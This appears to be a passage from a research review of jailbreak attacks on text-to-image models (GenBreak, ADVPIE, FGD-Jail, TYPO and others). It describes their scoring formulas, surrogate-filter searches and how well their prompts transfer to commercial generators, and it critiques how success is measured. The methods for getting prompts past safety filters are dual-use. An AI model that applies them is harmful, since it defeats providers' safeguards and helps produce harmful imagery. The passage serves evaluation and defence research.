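For violence and hate, GenBreak averages the scores of only two detectors: LlavaGuard, which gives either 0 or 1, and MHSC, which gives a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, LlavaGuard alone determines what counts as harmful, because the average can't exceed 0.5 when LlavaGuard gives 0, and almost any MHSC score takes it above 0.5 when LlavaGuard gives 1. Averaging therefore offers less protection than it appears to against images that fool one detector but not the other.

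On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this made little practical difference. GenBreak's images for violence and hate averaged at least 0.93, which requires an MHSC average of at least 0.86. Both detectors therefore classified most of the images as harmful. This may not hold for the commercial services, which run other generators.

For the tests on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, Wang and colleagues used Grok 4 Fast, a multimodal model that had played no part in training, to rate the images. It rates them on a written scale, which is an improvement on a yes-or-no label. But nudity scores from 0.4 to 0.6 on that scale mean a suggestive picture with no genitals or female breasts exposed, so a threshold of 0.5 can still include images that many people would consider mild.

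They also compared their detectors' scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71. This is fairly strong, but one set of scores accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. More importantly, a correlation measures whether people and detectors rank images similarly, not whether they agree on how harmful the images are. If people had rated every image 0.3 points lower, the correlation would be the same, but far fewer images would pass the threshold by human ratings.

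Wang and colleagues also found that harmful content often got through when it appeared in an artistic style or as a small part of a busy scene. Qu and colleagues had found similar blind spots in detectors. Some of the images that got through this way may be less harmful to look at.

### ADVPIE's two-part test

A later attack, ADVPIE, combines evasion and harm by subtraction instead of multiplication. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, are interested in prompts that look innocent but give harmful images. A judge model scores both the prompt and the image from −1 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the attack tries to raise

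s = w · harm(image) − (1 − w) · harm(prompt)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. An innocent prompt with a harmful image gets the highest possible score, 1, whatever the weight. An explicit prompt with a harmful image gets 2w − 1, and an innocent prompt with a harmless image gets 1 − 2w. If w is below one half, the harmless pair beats the explicit one, and the search drifts towards prompts that achieve nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore give the image more weight.

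ADVPIE works without training a model. For each token, it keeps a running average of the scores of prompts containing that token, then makes tokens with high averages more likely in the next prompt. It also shows the model that writes the prompts the most harmful ones so far and compares the latest two prompts.

An attack succeeds only if OpenAI's moderation service classifies the prompt as safe and a separate judge finds at least one of three images harmful. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, since Jin and colleagues found that the service caught only 30% of ordinary harmful requests.

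Ma and colleagues report both bypass and success rates in their tests of ADVPIE's components, so the harmful share can be calculated here too, per prompt instead of per image. For sexual content on a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained for safety, 55% of prompts passed and 38% succeeded, so 69% of the prompts that passed also succeeded. Without the guidance from earlier prompts, 38% passed and 22% succeeded, a share of 58%. The guidance therefore increased both the bypass rate and the harmful share.

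The choice of judge affects ADVPIE's measured success rate far more than any component of the attack does. The table shows this rate on four generators, according to three automatic judges and a majority of three people. Gemma is a small multimodal model, and SafeSearch is Google's commercial image checker.

| Generator | Gemma | LlavaGuard | SafeSearch | People (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
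| Stable Diffusion 1.5, retrained for safety | 30% | 25% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained for safety | 33% | 24% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 58% | 45% | 1.7% | 12% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 59% | 50% | 1.2% | 11% |

Gemma also guides the attack, so its figures have the same weakness as GenBreak's. LlavaGuard does not guide the attack, and under LlavaGuard's ratings ADVPIE still beat ART on FLUX by 50% to 31%. SafeSearch gives very low rates because it covers few kinds of harm, mainly adult content and violence.

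The human ratings change the conclusions most. The newer generators are about twice as vulnerable as the two retrained for safety according to the two multimodal judges, but all four are about equally vulnerable according to people. With 220 prompt-image pairs per generator, the margin of error is four or five points, so a twofold difference should have been visible in the human ratings.

The human and automatic results differ partly because they were counted differently. The automatic judges could find harm in any of three images per prompt, whereas people assessed one prompt and image at a time and also had to find the prompt innocent. If each image had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds would be 39%, which is enough to explain Gemma's 33% on the retrained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. For FLUX, the same calculation turns 11% into 30%,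 only about half of Gemma's 59%. Gemma and the human raters must therefore have disagreed about many of the images or prompts on the newer generators.

The raters also disagreed. On FLUX, all three recognised a success in 2% of the pairs, and at least one did in 37%. A majority recognised a success in only 11% to 15% of pairs, which is too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the prompts reliably produce harmful images. Their ranking of the attacks is better supported, since ADVPIE beat ART and the two other attacks by majority vote on every generator.

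## Attacks that never query the target, and why prompts transfer

ADVPIE learns from images the target returns, so it has to query the target many times. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to finish the prompt before sending anything. DACA and PGJ work this way, but they can't check whether a rewrite will pass the filter or still give the intended picture. FGD-Jail, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates both without querying the target.

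### The gap between filter and generator

The attack exploits what Li and colleagues call the filter-generator discrepancy. The filter and the generator process the same text for different purposes, so rewording it can affect one more than the other.

Let x be the original request, x′ the altered prompt and c a visual concept in the request. A_F and A_G measure how clearly the filter and the generator recognise that concept. The ideal change satisfies two conditions:

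- A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c)
- A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

An adversarial prompt works when the filter largely stops recognising the concept but the generator still does as well as before. To transfer, the prompt has to meet both conditions again on a system the attacker has never used.

Nobody can measure A_F or A_G directly on an unknown service, so FGD-Jail replaces them with scores from public models. On the filter side it uses two surrogates, a small text classifier and a language model built for moderation, and takes the higher of their risk scores:

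R(x′) = max(R_classifier(x′), R_language model(x′))

This score is low only if both surrogates consider the prompt safe. On the generator side, the attack compares the CLIP embeddings of the two prompts. An evolutionary search then looks for the prompt with the highest value of

cos(E(x), E(x′)) − λR(x′) − Ω(x′)

where E is the CLIP text encoder, λ sets the weight of the risk and Ω penalises prompts that lose parts of the original scene. Once the risk falls below a threshold, the search drops the λR term. When Li and colleagues pushed the risk lower still, they got prompts that were "safe but semantically hollow", which passed the filter but no longer produced the intended content. They also acknowledge that no score computed from text alone fully captures what a generator will draw.

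### Six pairs of filter and generator

Li and colleagues tested the attack with 150 requests, 120 of them for adult content. They placed two filters, a DistilBERT classifier and Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, in front of three generators. The table shows success with four images per prompt, measured first with MHSC and then with Q16.

| Filter | Generator | FGD-Jail | PGJ |
|---|---|---|---|
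| DistilBERT | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50% / 53% | 29% / 27% |
| DistilBERT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 35% / 36% | 28% / 24% |
| DistilBERT | SDXL | 19% / 33% | 21% / 25% |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32% / 33% | 18% / 19% |
| ShieldGemma | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25% / 23% | 19% / 17% |
| ShieldGemma | SDXL | 14% / 23% | 13% / 17% |

FGD-Jail averaged 29.2% when measured with MHSC and 33.3% with Q16, compared with about 21% for PGJ, the best of the five earlier attacks. With one image per prompt, its averages were 23.6% and 26.0%. With ShieldGemma as the filter and one image per prompt, MMA-Diffusion scored slightly higher than FGD-Jail on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but had computed its prompts using that generator's text encoder.

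Although the two averages are close, the detectors disagree on SDXL, where Q16 counts far more successes. Q16 is also an odd choice for a set in which four out of five requests are sexual. As a filter in T2I-RiskyPrompt, it reduced the success rate of requests for explicit pornography only from 98% to 83%. Li and colleagues don't report how often the 150 unaltered requests succeed, so it is unclear how much of the 29% or 33% is due to the attack.

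### What a second surrogate adds

To see whether one surrogate filter would have been enough, Li and colleagues repeated the search with each of them alone.

| Surrogate filter | Passed DistilBERT | Passed ShieldGemma | Average success (MHSC / Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 80% | 11% | 25.2% / 28.6% |
| Language model only | 66% | 43% | 29.7% / 32.2% |
| Both | 75% | 49% | 29.2% / 33.3% |

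Prompts tuned to the small classifier passed the other classifier 80% of the time but almost always failed against ShieldGemma, a language model. Prompts tuned to ShieldGemma still passed the DistilBERT classifier 66% of the time. Transfer therefore fails mostly in one direction, from the small classifier to the language model, although Li and colleagues describe the two cases as mirror images.

Adding the second surrogate to the language model also helped less than expected from the design. It raised the bypass rate on each filter but hardly changed average success. With ShieldGemma as the filter, the language model alone had a higher four-image success rate on all three generators, because a larger share of the prompts that passed produced harmful images, even though fewer passed.

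The surrogates cover the types of both target filters, so the test shows that an attacker can prepare for two known types of filter without knowing which one the target uses. It doesn't show what happens when the target uses a third type or checks the finished image.

### The test on GPT-image-2

Li and colleagues also sent prompts to GPT-image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. They call its safeguards unknown, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) outlines them: classifiers that check the text, others that check uploaded pictures, and a final check on the generated image.

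| Attack | Passed | One image (MHSC / Q16) | Four images (MHSC / Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 93% | 0% / 2% | 2% / 13% |
| SneakyPrompt | 82% | 9% / 4% | 11% / 33% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 0% / 13% | 13% / 33% |
| PGJ | 78% | 2% / 4% | 20% / 22% |
| U3-Attack | 82% | 0% / 4% | 18% / 36% |
| FGD-Jail | 93% | 22% / 22% | 27% / 40% |

(U3-Attack, which Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen*, introduced, prepares a set of rewordings once and reuses it for any request.)

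The earlier attacks passed 78% to 100% of the time, but with one attempt per prompt, MHSC flagged a harmful image for at most 9% of their prompts. A high pass rate on this service is weak evidence that an attack produces harmful images, because 75.2% of the prompts in OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0 returned a safe image.

Li and colleagues don't give the sample size, but every percentage they report matches a whole number of successes out of 45, so they probably used 45 prompts. FGD-Jail's 22% would then be ten successes and SneakyPrompt's 9% would be four. FGD-Jail's true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 36%. The difference between ten successes and four could be due to chance, but a difference between ten and zero almost certainly isn't.

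The two detectors, MHSC and Q16, agree on FGD-Jail's results with one image but on little else. With one image, MHSC counted no successes for MMA-Diffusion and four for SneakyPrompt, while Q16 counted six and two, respectively. With four images, FGD-Jail's lead over U3-Attack shrinks to two prompts under Q16.

False alarms can explain many of the four-image results. In JailbreakDiffBench, Q16 wrongly flagged 6.4% of harmless images and MHSC flagged 4.2%. If an attack produced only harmless images and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among four images would be

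- 1 − (1 − 0.064)⁴ ≈ 23% for Q16
- 1 − (1 − 0.042)⁴ ≈ 16% for MHSC

Most of the earlier attacks' four-image rates are below these figures or not far above them, so those attacks may have produced hardly any harmful images on GPT-image-2. Errors probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figures somewhat. FGD-Jail's 22% with one image is well above both false-alarm rates. It is the best evidence in the table that a zero-query attack can get harmful images from this service, although nobody checked the images by hand.

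### Tests on other recent models

GPT-image-2 is still the newest OpenAI model in the published attack tests, although OpenAI has since released Images 2.5 and 2.6. *CollageAttack* (2026) tested GPT-image-2 in September alongside Seedream 5.0 Lite, Wan2.7, HiDream-O1 and FLUX.2.

*TYPO* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete transfer matrix for current commercial models. Its attack, like ETCH, produces harmful writing inside an image, such as readable instructions. GPT-5 rated the severity and usefulness of the writing from 0 to 5, and an image counted as a success if it scored at least 4.

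| Source of the prompts | GPT-image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Lite | Qwen-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 95% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 66% | 96% | 74% | 81% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 57% | 72% | 91% | 78% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 68% | 76% | 83% | 93% |
| Unaltered requests | 0% | 12% | 29% | 10% |

The four models come from different companies, and even the weakest transfer, from Seedream to GPT-image-2, reached 57% against a baseline of zero. This is strong evidence that prompts for harmful writing transfer between models. It is weaker evidence for violent or sexual scenes, which developers have spent years building image checkers to detect. The judge also rated how useful the instructions looked but did not test whether they were correct.

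For adult content, older attacks do much worse. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on Seedream 5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro and found success rates between 1% and 33%. MMA-Diffusion did best on both models, which is surprising because language models usually detect its jumbled prompts. Tests with fixed prompts may understate what a persistent attacker can do. Yang and colleagues, and Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, describe attacks that adapt each new prompt to the defences they encounter.

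### Similar internal representations

One explanation for why a prompt built on one system works on another is that separately trained models come to represent text in similar ways. An input that exploits a flaw in one model's representation would then exploit the same flaw in another's.

The best evidence for this comes from chatbots. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, giving 380 source-target pairs. It applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. It defines a jailbreak's strength as the average harm score of the ten replies and its success as the highest score.

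To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which other prompts lay closest to each one inside each model. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is 1 if both models place the same prompts next to each other and 0 if they have no neighbours in common.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

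A correlation like this could have another cause, such as shared training data, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 instructions, using only harmless instructions. In one pair, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is much better evidence than a correlation, although the experiment doesn't fully isolate similarity, because imitation also changes a model's style and abilities.

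The finding about strength should apply to images too, so a prompt that produces a harmful image in nine of ten attempts should be more likely to transfer than one that succeeded once. Most studies of image generators don't separate the two. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges overestimate transfer because they count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Studies of image generators make the same mistake when they treat a bypass rate as a success rate.

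The finding about similarity is harder to apply to image generators, because a guarded one has a separate filter, whereas a chatbot's refusals come from the same network as its answers. Two systems could have nearly identical generators and very different filters, or the reverse. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why 95% of the prompts found on Erased Stable Diffusion worked on Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting but only 18% worked the other way.

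Two studies of other kinds of model suggest which similarities between models help attacks transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manipulated pictures transferred well between models with related vision encoders but poorly between those with unrelated ones, even when the models shared a language model. The component that first processes the input mattered most, and in an image generator that component is the text encoder. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that changes to an image's pixels transferred between image classifiers, while changes made directly to the classifiers' internal representations hardly did. Two models can therefore respond alike even if their internal representations are not interchangeable. Prompts are ordinary inputs, so this limit on transfer applies less to them than to the vectors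 that Han and colleagues fed into models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Li and colleagues' results allow a rough test on image generators. The next table shows how many of the prompts that passed ShieldGemma gave at least one harmful image in four, according to MHSC.

| Attack | Prompts that passed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 48 | 96% | 40% | 50% |
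| FGD-Jail | 74 | 65% | 51% | 28% |
| PGJ | 56 | 48% | 52% | 34% |

MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which match embeddings in the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, nearly always worked on that model. They lost more than half their effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which adds other encoders, while PGJ's prompts, written in ordinary English, lost none. The difference in encoders probably accounts for much of MMA-Diffusion's loss, because a general drop in the newer model's adult content should have weakened PGJ's prompts too. However, PGJ's requests may have been milder by the time they passed the filter, and each figure is based on only a few dozen prompts.

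### Filters built alike

A prompt may also transfer because the new filter resembles the old one. Companies have few filtering methods to choose from, and many filters are small classifiers trained on similar collections of unsafe text. If this explanation is right, a prompt's chance of passing should depend on the type of filter, not on the generator behind it.

The single-surrogate test fits this well, at least for prompts tuned to a classifier. The earlier attacks' bypass rates on the two filters also fit it well.

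| Attack | Passed DistilBERT | Passed ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 3% | 32% |
| DACA | 34% | 59% |
| SneakyPrompt | 33% | 33% |
| U3-Attack | 15% | 13% |
| PGJ | 61% | 37% |
| FGD-Jail | 75% | 49% |

ShieldGemma was harder to bypass than the classifier mainly for PGJ and FGD-Jail, although Li and colleagues call it consistently harder. MMA-Diffusion and DACA bypassed ShieldGemma much more often than they bypassed the classifier, and each filter misses prompts that the other catches.

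Similar filters can explain why prompts pass, but not why the resulting images are harmful. DACA passed ShieldGemma more often than FGD-Jail did, yet it succeeded only 11% to 17% of the time with four images. Similar filters also don't easily explain the matrix for harmful writing, unless four companies independently left the same gap. They may have, since older image checkers weren't trained to read text.

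### Generators that understand language better

An indirect description works only if the generator understands what it implies. As generators get better at understanding language, such prompts could therefore transfer to more of them.

In T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues sent the same risky requests to eight open generators without filters. The table lists the generators from weakest to strongest, as ranked by HiDream's developers. Each percentage is the share of requests that produced a risky image in two attempts.

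| Generator | Explicit pornography | Average of 12 non-sexual types | Average of all 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| PixArt | 20.8% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| SDXL | 70.7% | 84.2% | 82.0% |
| FLUX | 95.5% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| CogView4 | 76.0% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 97.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

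Risk generally rises with a model's ability. The selection of requests favours Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but the other six models follow the order of ability except for PixArt, which has the lowest overall average although it ranks above Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ability.

PixArt's low average comes entirely from sexual content. In the 12 other categories, it produced risky images more often than Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about as often as SDXL, as its ability would predict. Its weights appear to contain safeguards, which suggests that more capable models don't have to be riskier. Success rates for explicit pornography show no upward trend across the eight models, while the largest increases are in subjects that need more skill to draw. Requests for logos, for example, succeeded 74% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 97% on HiDream, and the success rate for drug crimes rose from 74%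 to 99%.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, reached a similar result by comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that generate images. With external filters off, the two diffusion models responded to long, descriptive prompts with unsafe images 28% and 20% of the time, while the language models did so 30% to 61% of the time. When Leng and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced damaged or unrelated pictures and no unsafe ones, while several of the language models still produced unsafe images.

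The damaged images suggest that some outputs count as safe only because the model failed to generate a proper picture. For 50 prompts taken from 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned a damaged image 80% of the time, and 99.4% of all damaged images from unsafe prompts counted as safe. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the images were still damaged, so a reaction to the unsafe words can't be the main cause. In a transfer test, a damaged image would look like successful resistance to the attack. A later version of the same generator could lose this apparent resistance without any change to its safeguards.

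These two studies used requests that had not been optimised to get past a filter, so they measure what generators can draw, not how well adversarial prompts transfer. Zhang and colleagues' test of MJA did use adversarial prompts, but the image checker may explain why they succeeded less often on newer generators.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Both explanations can apply to the same prompt, which can pass because two filters are similar and then succeed because two encoders are similar. But the two explanations predict different results.

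| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Adversarial prompts keep more of their advantage over plain requests when the new text encoder resembles the old one | Equal transfer to similar and dissimilar encoders |
| Filters built alike | The same prompts pass filters of the same type, whichever generator follows | Prompts tuned to one type of filter pass every type equally well |
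| Better understanding | Plain and indirect requests both give more harmful images on stronger generators | Stronger generators respond more only to computed prompts |

A fair test would run one fixed set of prompts, and the unaltered requests behind them, through every combination of several filters and generators. It would need at least two filters of each type and at least two generators with the same encoder. Researchers should record the result for each prompt, because two filters can have the same bypass rate while letting through entirely different prompts. They should also generate images for the prompts each filter blocks. Otherwise only the prompts that pass the filter reach the generator, and the filter's effect can't be separated from the generator's.

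An experiment on a single model could test whether prompts transfer because models share representations or because they understand prompts better. Esser and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 so that it can also run without its T5 encoder. Switching T5 off changes how the model processes the prompt but keeps its weights and training images the same, which no comparison between different generators has done. With T5 off, computed prompts should work better if they transfer through a shared CLIP encoder, and indirect descriptions in ordinary English should work worse if transfer depends on understanding.
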